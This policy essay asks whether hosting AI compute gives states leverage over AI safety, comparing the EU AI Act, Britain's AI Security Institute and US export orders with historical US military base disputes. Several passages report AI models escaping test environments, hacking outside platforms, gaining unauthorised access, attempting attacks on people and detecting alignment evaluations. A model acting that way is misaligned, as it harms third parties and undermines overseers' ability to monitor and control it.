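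On June 26, two weeks after the order, Lutnick let more than 100 institutions and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes the institutions as American companies and government agencies. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, but Anthropic kept negotiating with the government over which foreign organisations could have Mythos 5.

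No published account shows that countries hosting American compute did any better than the rest. The order applied to every foreign person. Britain has many American data centres and got a flat refusal. The UAE, where OpenAI was building its largest foreign site, has no reported exemption either. After the ban, Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that strategic partners should be part of the process "rather than having something that gets imposed" (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026). He would have had less reason to say that if his government had a private exemption.

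A host had few chances to get special treatment, however. Nobody had access to either model until June 26, and from July 1 anyone could use Fable 5. Later in the summer, a host might have received Mythos 5 before other countries did, but no report shows this. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cites reports that Washington hadn't meant to target its allies but wanted Anthropic to withdraw the models while it assessed them.

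There is also no sign that a host threatened action against American data centres on its territory. The episode shows that hosting brought no automatic exemption, but not what a determined host could have obtained. A government would be taking a bold step, though, if it threatened Washington over a model that came back in 18 days.

The US government, meanwhile, got changes to Anthropic's safety practice. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new safeguard that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic also promised to give US agencies expanded access to important new models before release, to tell them quickly about significant ways around its safeguards, and to set aside computing power for government tests. Some of this continued earlier work rather than resulting from the order. Still, these changes are close to what a host concerned about AI safety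 might request, and the US government got them through its authority over the company, regardless of where the machines were.

### What a host can still do

The opposing reply is that the building is still fully subject to local law. A host can tax it, regulate it, cut off its electricity or send in the police. The operator must obey local law as long as it wants to stay, and an American passport doesn't protect its local staff.

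Richardson and colleagues found reports of serious setbacks, such as delays and cancellations, at 12% of the data-centre projects in their dataset. The most common causes were political or regulatory problems in the host country and shortages of money, energy, skilled people or chips. Dutch projects repeatedly ran into trouble with environmental rules. Host governments do hold up projects, including those with foreign partners. But the rules they enforce mostly concern buildings and their surroundings, and companies may accept limits on water or land use more readily than they would accept a foreign inspector with access to their models.

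A host could still pass a safety law, perhaps requiring every operator on its territory to keep records of large AI jobs, report serious incidents and allow inspections. Richardson and colleagues cite earlier proposals for governments to have operators keep records and check developers' promises. They focus mainly on what the United States could do with American operators abroad, but a host could apply the same idea to any company on its soil. The law's effect would depend on what an operator can observe of a developer's work.

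The host's hardest problem is that it can usually stop a developer's work but not direct it. It can shut down a data centre, but it can't make engineers in California run a test. The Commerce Department had a similar limitation in June. It couldn't rewrite Fable 5's safeguards itself, but it could block all foreign users' access to the model, and Anthropic changed the safeguards to restore that access.

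Washington's order took the models away from everyone. The UAE could do less by cutting the power to Stargate UAE, because OpenAI could send its users' requests to data centres in other countries, and most customers might notice only slower answers. The threat would be more serious if OpenAI had no spare capacity, but cutting the power would also leave G42, the UAE's own national champion, with idle chips.

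## The case that influence over AI safety comes from markets and expertise

A government that wants OpenAI to test its models differently could threaten the company's sales rather than its power supply. Supporters of the third view think a state without frontier developers gets most of its influence over AI safety this way, or by becoming so good at testing models that developers want its help, neither of which requires hosting compute.

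The European Union is the main example of influence through the market. It hosts little AI compute, but it has about 450 million people and many companies that buy AI services. Britain is the main example of influence through testing.

### Rules for selling in Europe

The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company trained it. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many kinds of task. Providers must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

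The Act places further duties on providers of the most powerful models. It presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, about a month's work for 10,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed. The provider must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of human control, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Finally, it must secure the model and the physical infrastructure behind it, so a European official could in principle ask about the guards at a data centre in Abu Dhabi.

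These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A 2026 amendment to the Act, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to December 2027, and the rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products to August 2028. It didn't change the enforcement date for the largest models.

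Suppose a developer earns $40 billion a year, a fifth of it in the EU. The largest possible fine would be $1.2 billion, while losing the European market would cost $8 billion in revenue every year. The year's delay in the Carnegie model had a one-time cost of $543 million. A market also lasts longer than chips, which wear out after four years.

But the EU would suffer too. European companies could switch to a competitor if it shut out one developer, but they would have to use weaker models if it shut out every American developer. So the threat is most believable against one company at a time, or over demands that are easy to meet.

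### Enforcement so far

Outsiders can't easily tell which developers have complied. In 2025, the Commission endorsed a code of practice that sets out one way to meet the duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it that year, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, and according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a provider can also comply another way.

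The AI Office sent those first requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

The Office faced a harder case that summer after two incidents. An OpenAI agent (a model that carries out many steps on its own) escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and demanded more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

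Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. This is probably because the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, and these models did the damage during testing. If the Act doesn't cover such testing, the EU can influence what developers sell but has much less influence over what they do in their own laboratories, where some of the worst accidents could happen.

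In November, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been and how they had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter urging EU leaders to fully enforce the Act, which would mean moving from questions to evaluations, and to fines and removal from the market if necessary. The signatories complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

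The Office needs staff to check those declarations. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the Office's powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Office also hires outside help, including METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models.

The EU has rules and penalties that a host such as the UAE would struggle to negotiate, but it hasn't yet shown that it can use them to change a developer's behaviour. Its main result so far is that OpenAI and Anthropic have a legal reason to answer its questions.

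### How rare such rules are

Few other states use their markets this way. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) surveys rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, counting the EU as one. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators. They worked only from the original texts, using AI to help extract provisions, and outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction. They sorted the provisions into risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Unlike most earlier surveys, they also recorded where they had searched and found nothing.

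The study found 382 provisions in 101 documents, only 22% of them in binding law. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had their own binding law that applied to general-purpose AI. Most of the others had only guidance, strategies or bills that hadn't passed, although EU law covers France and Germany.

Binding duties on model developers were rarer still. Only the EU and South Korea required providers across the whole economy to assess risks. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, six were binding, and ninety relied on or allowed self-assessment. Schwab and colleagues count a South Korean provision that obliges developers to evaluate their models, although their abstract says no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a requirement. No jurisdiction outside the EU required providers to report serious AI incidents. Even the EU's rule for the largest models requires reporting only "without undue delay", so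 a developer that takes three weeks could argue that it was on time.

The UAE imposed no binding duties on developers. The only binding provisions the researchers found there were two restrictions in the data-protection rules of a Dubai financial free zone.

The study covers what the texts require, and practice can differ. For example, a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take a ministry's "guidance" to mean "obey". The study also leaves out defence and national security, where a host's agreements with Washington might well fall. Its categories are based partly on the AI Act, which helps the EU come out on top. These limits cast little doubt on the main finding, since a binding duty on developers would be hard to miss in a search of statutes.

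If the EU has nearly the only strong rules, safety in other countries depends partly on whether developers follow those rules everywhere. Schwab and colleagues review an argument that they won't. Companies rebuilt their data systems to comply with the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, and had little reason to keep a weaker version for other markets. An AI developer, however, could offer the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork, giving the EU a full risk assessment and Brazil a short summary.

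The opposing argument is that the code of practice applies its safety measures to the model itself. Building a different model for each market would cost too much, so a developer that signs the code follows it worldwide.

Both arguments are probably right, but about different safety practices. A developer needs to test only once whether a model can help someone make a bioweapon, because the result holds in every country. It can more easily vary a filter on the model's answers, and could turn it on in France and off in Brazil. It could also send incident reports only to the AI Office.

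### Britain's testers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of a government taskforce and opened after an AI safety summit in November 2023. AISI has a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to government supercomputers. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that tracks AI policy, calls it the world's first government-backed AI safety body and the model for institutes in the United States, Japan, Canada and elsewhere.

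Developers give the institute access to some models before release. Its staff measure what a model can do, including in dangerous areas such as hacking, and try to get around its safeguards. They also run uplift tests, in which they check whether people do better at a dangerous task with the model than without it. The developer can then fix problems before releasing the model to the public.

Developers choose which models to submit for testing, under voluntary agreements. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill. They credit AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through testing before release, which suggests why developers cooperate. Developers get skilled testers at the government's expense, and they would rather learn about a weakness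 privately from AISI than from the press after launch. However, the number of vulnerabilities found doesn't show how many releases changed as a result.

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues more broadly that testing brings influence because even developers can't fully explain why a large model behaves as it does. Other people therefore have to judge the model by tests, audits and certificates, and authority shifts towards whoever runs them. Tran applies this theory to South Korea, Singapore and India. But the testing methods that Schwab and colleagues found in Singapore and India were published for others to use, with no duty to apply them, so their influence depends on developers finding them useful.

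The institute can also publish what it finds. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) described how the Anthropic model had tried to attack real people during one of the institute's tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, so a good result is less informative.

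In the July incident with Mythos 5, British government testers were already running the model while Anthropic was still negotiating with Washington over which foreign organisations could have it. Their testing skill may have got them early access, though their government's closeness to Washington could also explain it.

The institute can't make a developer hand over a model or fix a fault, and it can't block a release. *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists statutory access to models, mandatory incident reporting and a "power to stop" among the gaps in British law.

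Schwab and colleagues found evaluation bodies in eleven of the twenty jurisdictions they studied, but only the EU's AI Office could act on what it found. The Office is short of the skilled staff that the British institute has. Together the two bodies would make a fairly strong regulator. The Commission's November question about monitoring suggests how they could already help each other, since the institute had been publishing warnings about monitoring since May.

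### The Paris Call

States can also ask for safety promises through diplomacy. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common risk limits.

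The words "where appropriate" greatly weaken the promise, because without common limits to settle when testing is appropriate, each company can probably decide for itself. Anthropic was already giving British testers its models before release, so the promise of outside testing required little new of it. The promise might have meant more for companies such as Meta, which didn't sign and had also refused the EU's code. Google, the United States and China didn't sign either.

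The shared alerts could be more useful, because a country that hears about a rogue agent within a day can check its own networks. Neither the AI Act nor the British institute gives countries outside Europe that information. But the signatories have only promised to share it, and they face no penalty if they don't.

Brussels is also seeking a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN, but it hasn't persuaded President Trump. Uuk reports that European officials hope for more from Congress, where Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres.

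### American pressure

Sceptics can reply that influence from markets and expertise is as vulnerable to US pressure as influence from data centres. In December 2026 Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, opposed compulsory testing of frontier models. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports his warning that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it legislated alone. Three years earlier, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* had said that the testers' findings would inform regulation. If a government is afraid to make voluntary testing compulsory, it can influence developers only as long as they agree with it.

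The United States can also put pressure on the EU. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, about Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains that the EU has joined. Under the draft, members can't also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Nobody outside the department seems to know whether the letter was sent. Brookings also expects that if middle powers tried to build their own AI together, Washington could respond by attaching conditions to chip licences or using its security relationships to discourage them. It could use the same tools against a safety rule it disliked.

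Brookings accepts that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave, but it calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management". In June, for example, when Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, European customers lost both, and nothing in the AI Act could restore access. The Commission can set conditions on models that companies want to sell, but it can't make Washington allow the sale.

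The best reply is that American pressure constrains hosts at least as much as it constrains regulators of large markets. The UAE needs Washington's goodwill every time it wants new chips for a data center, while the European Commission can send OpenAI questions without anyone's permission. An American company that ignores the deadline to answer risks a fine even if its government supports it. Washington could retaliate against the EU with tariffs or chip controls, but it would be risking a much larger trading relationship than the one it has with the UAE, and American developers would lose European revenue if the dispute got bad enough.

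Voluntary testing has also continued through a change of US administration. The institute described its tests of companies' models in 2024, and in late 2026 it was still getting models before release. This is some evidence that developers find the arrangement useful, but weaker evidence that they would accept an unwelcome verdict.

### Separating the effect of hosting

Britain and France are poor places to test these views, because each has customers, testers and data centres. If a developer gives Britain early access to a model, any of the three could be the reason. Places where one advantage is much larger than the others are more informative.

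| Place | AI compute | Customers | Testing body | Binding safety duties on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Under 5% of the world's high-performance share in 2025 | Very many | AI Office, with 36 evaluation staff | Yes |
| South Korea | No major publicly known AI cluster in mid-2026 | Fairly many | Safety institute without enforcement powers | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Many American data centres | Fairly many | More than 100 technical staff | No, but voluntary testing before release |
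| United Arab Emirates | One of the largest sites outside the United States, under construction | Few | None in the twenty-jurisdiction study | No |

This fits the third view fairly well. The places with binding duties host little compute, and the UAE, which is staking the most on hosting, has no such duties. But there are only four cases, and the UAE may never have asked for safety terms. Chatham House argues that Abu Dhabi used its capital, energy and location to extract substantial concessions, including a place in the American data-centre system and access to advanced models. So the UAE could have had leverage and used it for something other than safety.

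A better test would look at what each safety term covers and what it depends on. If a country won the term by hosting compute, the term should cover the machines on its soil and be stronger for a larger site. If the term comes from market access, it should apply to every model sold in the country, including one running on servers in Texas. If testers have access because of their expertise, that access should shrink if the institute loses its best staff, however many data centres the country has.

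EU members share the same AI Act. If France won safety terms from a developer building there, and a member with no large data centre got nothing beyond the Act, the European market couldn't explain the difference. Testing skill still could, since France has an AI testing institute and many members don't. A better comparison would be between a member that hosts a large data centre and one that doesn't, where neither has an institute.

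Researchers could check whether developers gave Britain's testers more access before or after agreeing to build data centres there. Cancelled projects would be even more informative, and there should be some to examine, since some of the setbacks that Richardson and colleagues recorded were cancellations. If a developer dropped a British data centre and kept sending its models to AISI, hosting probably wasn't the reason for the access.

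## Can a host refuse, and what does refusal cost? Evidence from military bases

Frontier data centres abroad are too few and too new to show what happens when a host makes demands. Military bases involve a similar bargain and have a much longer record. The United States has kept bases in allied countries since the 1940s. It spends heavily on runways, docks and housing that it can't take home, usually in much weaker countries and under agreements that expire after some years. The host can make demands when an agreement expires, and can refuse to let the United States use the bases when it goes to war.

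### Why small allies sometimes get their way

In 1971 the political scientist Robert Keohane argued in the *Foreign Policy* article "The Big Influence of Small Allies" that weak allies often got more out of Washington than their strength would suggest. Drawing on examples including Spain and Portugal, he described how allied governments could bargain directly, build ties with one part of the American government, or appeal to Congress, interest groups and the public. A base helps most with the armed services, because an air force that needs a runway in Spain will argue in Washington for keeping Spain happy.

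Keohane set out to explain influence and wrote from the American perspective, so his article has less about allies that asked and got nothing. Fifty years later, James's *Influencing the United States* took the allies' perspective and sorted their tactics into bargaining, lobbying and "bonding", which means building close political and institutional ties. Merchant's advice that Australia should make itself too useful to lose is close to bonding.

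In *Base politics*, Cooley (2008) compared Spain, the Philippines, South Korea, Turkey, Okinawa, the Azores, Japan, Italy and Central Asia to explain when hosts turn against the base agreements they have signed. The outcome depended mostly on how far the host's rulers relied on the deal to stay in power and whether its institutions were strong enough to hold governments to their agreements. A dictator who needs American support usually keeps the deal while the benefits last. When the dictator falls, politicians in the new democracy can attack the deal as part of the old regime. In an established democracy, disputes over bases tend to ease because parties and courts accept the agreement as binding.

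Calder's *Embattled Garrisons* (2007) compared bases around the world and reached a similar view about political change. In a University of Cambridge announcement of a seminar on the book, Calder said that "even a whiff of political pluralism" puts major pressure on foreign forces. Calder also sorted hosts into four patterns of base politics and, according to the review essay *The Political Science of Basing in Japan*, put Japan in the "compensation" pattern, in which benefits matter more than coercion.

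If Cooley and Calder are right, a host often reopens a deal because its own politics have changed, whether or not its bargaining position is strongest then. In the worked data-centre example, the host's leverage was greatest in the two years or so after the chips arrived, and a new government might not come to power in that time.

### Asking for money

Kyrgyzstan got the biggest rent increase. The United States opened an air base at Manas, the airport of the capital, Bishkek, in December 2001 to move troops and fuel to Afghanistan. By early 2009 it was paying $17.4 million a year in rent. That February, President Kurmanbek Bakiyev announced in Moscow that the base would close, just as Russia promised Kyrgyzstan about $2 billion in loans and aid. The United States raised the rent to $60 million and added money for the airport and other projects. Bakiyev let the Americans stay, and the two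 governments renamed the base a "transit center".

The United States was sending more troops to Afghanistan that year and had few other routes. It was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on the war, so an extra $43 million was trivial. By 2014 the troops were leaving. A later Kyrgyz government ended the lease, and the United States moved its transit hub to Romania. Kyrgyzstan lost the rent but suffered no great punishment.

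Kyrgyzstan more than tripled its rent for the base but had much less success with a request about American conduct. In December 2006, an American airman shot dead a Kyrgyz truck driver at a gate of the base. The Kyrgyz government asked Washington to waive the airman's immunity so that a local court could try the case, and Washington refused. An audit right would be closer to this kind of legal authority over Americans than to a higher rent.

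The Philippines asked the United States for $825 million a year to host the naval base at Subic Bay and the air base at Clark, and ended up with nothing. Mount Pinatubo erupted in June 1991 and buried Clark in ash, and the Americans gave that base up. Washington offered $203 million a year to keep Subic for ten more years. President Corazon Aquino accepted, but the Philippine Senate rejected the treaty in September 1991 by 12 votes to 11, leaving it well short of the two-thirds majority it needed.

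Price was only part of the Philippine Senate's objection. Many senators also wanted the bases gone because the United States had ruled the country as a colony and had backed its dictator, Ferdinand Marcos, until 1986. This fits Cooley's account of new democracies.

American forces left Subic in November 1992. The Philippines lost American payments and tens of thousands of jobs, although Subic later recovered as a commercial port. In 1995 Filipinos discovered that China had built structures on Mischief Reef, which the Philippines claims. An American fleet at Subic might not have prevented this, but the Philippine government evidently missed the protection, because it signed an agreement on visiting American forces in 1998.

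### Asking for weapons to leave or stay away

In 1988 the United States agreed to Spain's request to reduce American forces there, mainly by removing a wing of 72 F-16 fighters from Torrejón, just outside Madrid. The dictator Francisco Franco had let American forces in in 1953 in exchange for aid and recognition. After Spain became a democracy, the Socialist prime minister Felipe González promised to shrink the American presence as part of a referendum campaign to keep Spain in NATO.

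The base agreement was due to expire in May 1988, and Spain gave advance notice that it wouldn't renew it on the old terms. In January 1988 the United States agreed to remove the F-16s within about three years, but it kept the naval base at Rota and the air base at Morón. The new agreement ran for eight years and included none of the aid that had come with earlier ones, so González gave up that money to win the restriction. NATO planned to move the aircraft to Italy, so Washington had an alternative, but it was expensive and would have taken years to prepare.

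New Zealand lost more over its restriction. It had no large American base, but American warships visited. In 1984 it elected a Labour government under David Lange that had promised to keep nuclear weapons out. In February 1985, the government refused a visit by the destroyer USS Buchanan because the United States wouldn't say whether any of its ships carried nuclear weapons.

Washington cut back intelligence sharing and cancelled military exercises. In August 1986 it suspended its promise to defend New Zealand under ANZUS, the defence treaty that also includes Australia. It didn't impose trade sanctions. New Zealand put the ban into law in 1987 and has kept it since, while relations slowly recovered. An American warship visited again in 2016.

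New Zealand mattered little to American defence, so the United States could punish it without losing much. Washington also had reason to punish it publicly, because it worried that other allies would copy the ban. A developer would have a similar worry the first time a host asked for the right to audit it. Allowing one inspection might do the developer little harm, but every later host could ask for the same.

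Lange's government said its policy wasn't for export, so it didn't ask the United States to change how it armed ships elsewhere. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush removed short-range nuclear weapons from American surface ships worldwide, but he did so because the Cold War was ending.

### Refusing a war or a rebuke

In early 2003 the United States wanted to invade Iraq from the north, through Turkey, with about 62,000 troops. It offered Turkey about $6 billion in grants, part of which could have backed much larger loans. The two governments also negotiated terms for northern Iraq, where Turkey wanted to send its own troops and feared that the Kurds would win independence.

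On 1 March, the Turkish parliament voted 264 to 250 in favour, with 19 abstentions. The constitution required a majority of everyone present, so the motion failed by three votes. The invasion went ahead without the northern front. American ships carrying an army division's equipment had to sail around to Kuwait, and the division reached Iraq only after Baghdad had fallen.

Turkey lost the aid package and much of its influence over northern Iraq. The United States still offered it loans of up to $8.5 billion later that year, which Turkey never drew, and American forces kept using the air base at Incirlik for other missions. The refusal badly hurt the American plan, but the two countries remained allies.

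Turkey's leverage was greatest before the vote, while the ships were waiting offshore. The government used that time to negotiate over what would happen in Iraq, a matter well beyond the bases. Once parliament refused, Turkey had nothing left to offer in exchange for those terms.

Uzbekistan also wanted something other than money. American forces had used its Karshi-Khanabad air base since 2001 for the war in Afghanistan. In May 2005 Uzbek troops shot hundreds of people, most of them unarmed, in the city of Andijan. The United States called for an independent inquiry and supported the evacuation of refugees to Romania. At the end of July, President Islam Karimov gave American forces 180 days to leave the base.

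American forces had left by November 2005. Washington didn't withdraw its call for an inquiry, but it paid Uzbekistan about $23 million for past services at the base. Karimov signed an alliance treaty with Russia that same month. The break hurt both sides but was fairly short, and by 2009 the Americans were again sending supplies for Afghanistan through Uzbekistan. The United States could leave partly because it still had the Manas base in Kyrgyzstan. Its dependence on Manas helped Kyrgyzstan raise the rent in 2009.

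### The war with Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They hadn't consulted European governments beforehand, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Launches Review of US Military Presence in Europe*. Spain said the United States couldn't use Rota or Morón for strikes that the UN Charter didn't cover. Both bases are under Spanish command (Wilson, Madhani and Naishadham, 2026, *Spain denies cooperating with U.S. military operations in Middle East*). CTV News reports that the United States moved 15 aircraft, including refuelling tankers, out of the two bases.

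On 3 March, President Trump responded by threatening to cut off all trade with Spain. He also claimed that the United States could use the bases anyway, saying, "We could just fly in and use it." The next day the White House announced that Spain had agreed to cooperate, but the Spanish foreign minister denied it within minutes. On 30 March, Spain went further and closed its airspace to American flights taking part in the war, according to El Día's *España cierra su espacio aéreo a aviones de EE.UU* (2026).

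Spain was in a good position to resist a trade threat. Wilson and colleagues cite the Bank of Spain's estimate that goods exports to the United States were worth 1% of Spanish GDP, or €16 billion. Spain's total trade with the United States was 4.4% of GDP, compared with 10.1% for the EU as a whole. The EU also negotiates trade for all its members, so Washington couldn't easily single out one of them. In August, Axios' *Trump torches allies as Iran exposes limits of hard power* (2026) still described the embargo as a threat.

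Other threats followed. *Spain responds to reported US plans to punish NATO allies* (Muller, 2026) reports that an internal Pentagon email in April listed ways to punish allies that had withheld help, including suspending Spain from NATO. NATO's founding treaty has no procedure for suspending a member. In June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth opened a review of American bases in Europe that is due to take up to six months. One aim is to ensure that American access to bases and airspace is "clearly delineated and assured".

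Yet the American presence in Spain grew. A sixth destroyer, the USS John Basilone, arrived at Rota on 15 October under a 2022 deal between President Joe Biden and Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez (Landeta 2026, *USS John Basilone arrives in Cadiz*). The destroyers support NATO's missile defence, so the United States would hurt itself by moving them out of anger, as Montgomery and Bowman argued in November while the review was still under way (2026, *On American destroyers, avoid a self-inflicted wound in Spain*). Both are American defence analysts, and their article is the sort of help from inside Washington that Keohane described.

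A change of government in Spain may end the refusal before pressure from Washington does. In the election of 29 November, the conservative People's Party came first and won a majority together with the far-right Vox, according to Euronews' *Spain's Popular Party wins election, secures majority with far-right Vox* (2026). *Would Spain Again Say No to the Next Major Attack on Iran?* (Mamedov, 2026) cites a March poll in which 68% of Spaniards opposed the strikes and 53% supported barring the Americans from using the bases for them. Mamedov expects that a conservative government could allow refuelling or transit while still saying that it opposed the war, as Portugal's government did with its air base in the Azores. Spain could soon face this choice, since the House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* reports that fighting has resumed after a ceasefire.

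### Britain's conditional yes

Britain refused the first American request to use its bases, then granted access but tried to control how the Americans used them. On 1 March, after Iran had struck countries across the Gulf, Prime Minister Keir Starmer allowed American aircraft to use RAF Fairford in England and Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean for what the UK Government (2026) called a "specific and limited defensive purpose". The aircraft could destroy missiles in Iran before Iran fired them at British allies.

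Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) explains that, under the published legal advice, American aircraft flying from British bases could hit only the missile sites that threatened countries not previously involved in the war. They couldn't use the bases to protect American troops or Israel. Chatham House doubted that anyone could apply this distinction in practice, because the same Iranian site might fire at Israel one day and at Kuwait the next.

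On 20 March, Britain widened the permission to cover missile sites that Iran was using against ships in the Strait of Hormuz, according to the House of Commons Library's *Lebanon and the end of UN Interim Force in Lebanon's mandate*. By June, Fairford had more than 20 American bombers, which Air & Space Forces Magazine called the largest overseas deployment of American bombers in recent history. When a member of parliament asked in April how the government was helping to ensure that American strikes from British bases complied with the laws of war, the minister, Al Carns, replied that the government didn't comment on other countries' operations, according to Parallel Parliament's *Iran* (2026). British officials may have checked the target lists in private, but the public can't tell whether the strikes stayed within the limits.

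Britain gained little goodwill from its compromise. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that Trump repeatedly attacked Starmer for not doing enough. The Pentagon email also suggested reviewing American support for Britain's claim to the Falkland Islands, according to Euronews' *Pentagon email floats punishing NATO allies over Iran war* (2026).

### Hosts that didn't refuse

Some hosts that cooperated with Washington also faced its anger, so that anger can't be treated simply as a consequence of refusal. American forces used bases in Germany for Middle East operations, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). The Pentagon still moved in May to withdraw about 5,000 troops from Germany, after Chancellor Friedrich Merz publicly criticised Trump's Iran strategy. Spain, by contrast, gained a destroyer after refusing access. The two decisions had different histories, but a host couldn't have predicted whether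 it would be punished from how much access it had given.

The Gulf hosts did worst. Chatham House reports that they insisted they hadn't let the United States launch attacks on Iran from their territory, and that several had tried to talk Washington out of the war. Iran attacked Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Oman, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Bahrain and Iraq anyway. The United States normally keeps about 40,000 troops at almost 20 sites in the region, but hosting them didn't give these governments a veto over the war. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that by August the Pentagon was considering whether to rebuild the damaged bases.

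The Commerce Department gave the UAE's support as one reason for easing chip controls on the country in July, but nothing suggests that the UAE had made its help conditional on American restraint.

### Money, limits on use and influence elsewhere

Hosts have gained three things from bases: money, limits on what the partner does at the site, and influence over what the partner does elsewhere. For AI compute, a rule about which models may run in one data centre would be a limit at the site, while a safety commitment that covered a developer's models everywhere would be influence elsewhere.

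An older dispute suggests that a host can gain influence over issues other than the base itself. In 1961 the Kennedy administration began voting at the United Nations against Portuguese rule in Angola. Portugal's dictator, António Salazar, let the lease on the American air base in the Azores expire at the end of 1962 but allowed the Americans to stay without a new one. The Pentagon badly wanted the base for transatlantic flights. Over the next few years Washington softened its votes and criticism, partly to keep the base and partly because Portugal was a NATO member.

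After American aircraft killed 24 Pakistani soldiers in November 2011, Pakistan closed the roads that supplied NATO forces in Afghanistan and made the Americans leave Shamsi air base. It wanted an apology, higher transit fees and an end to American drone strikes on its territory. The longer supply route through Central Asia cost the United States about $100 million a month. After seven months, Pakistan accepted a carefully worded apology and the release of about $1.1 billion in delayed military payments, but the drone strikes continued.

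| Host and year | Money | Limits on use of the site | Influence elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal, 1962 | Little | Temporary stay without a lease | Softer American line on Angola |
| New Zealand, 1985 | None | No nuclear-armed ships | Didn't ask |
| Spain, 1988 | Gave up aid | F-16s left | Didn't ask |
| Philippines, 1991 | Lost $203 million a year | All forces left | Didn't ask |
| Turkey, 2003 | Lost about $6 billion in grants | No invasion from Turkey | Terms for northern Iraq, lost with the vote |
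| Uzbekistan, 2005 | About $23 million for past services | All forces left | Wanted less criticism, got none |
| Kyrgyzstan, 2009 | Rent rose to $60 million | Mostly a new name | Didn't ask |
| Pakistan, 2011 | Delayed payments released | Shamsi closed | Wanted an end to drone strikes, refused |
| Spain, 2026 | No payment reported | No strikes on Iran from its bases | The war continued |
| Britain, 2026 | No payment reported | Strikes on agreed missile sites only | None visible |

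Influence elsewhere looks rare. Portugal got some, and Turkey was offered some until its parliament voted. Uzbekistan and Pakistan asked for it and did not get it. Most other hosts seem not to have made influence a condition of anything, so the record is better evidence of what hosts want than of what the United States would refuse. Portugal's success also required little of Washington, which only had to say less about a distant colony. A developer that agreed to delay a model until it passed a host's tests would be giving up far more.

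The table isn't a fair sample because it leaves out the many hosts that renewed quietly. Some of those may have influenced American policy in private without ever threatening access to a base. James calls this "bonding", and it leaves little evidence. A count across all bases would be better, but researchers can easily count only outcomes like rent and aid. E-International Relations' *Review* of a book on base towns in Korea and Japan lists among the main lines of research why governments want or refuse bases and whether the bases do their military job. Researchers can study both questions without a list of what hosts asked for and didn't get, and governments have little reason to publish one.

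Limits on use, by contrast, are common and sometimes last for decades, as New Zealand's has for nearly forty years. The host almost always loses something by imposing them, though often less than Washington's first reaction suggested. The United States has been less lenient with hosts it could do without, which is partly why New Zealand lost a defence guarantee.

### How a data centre differs

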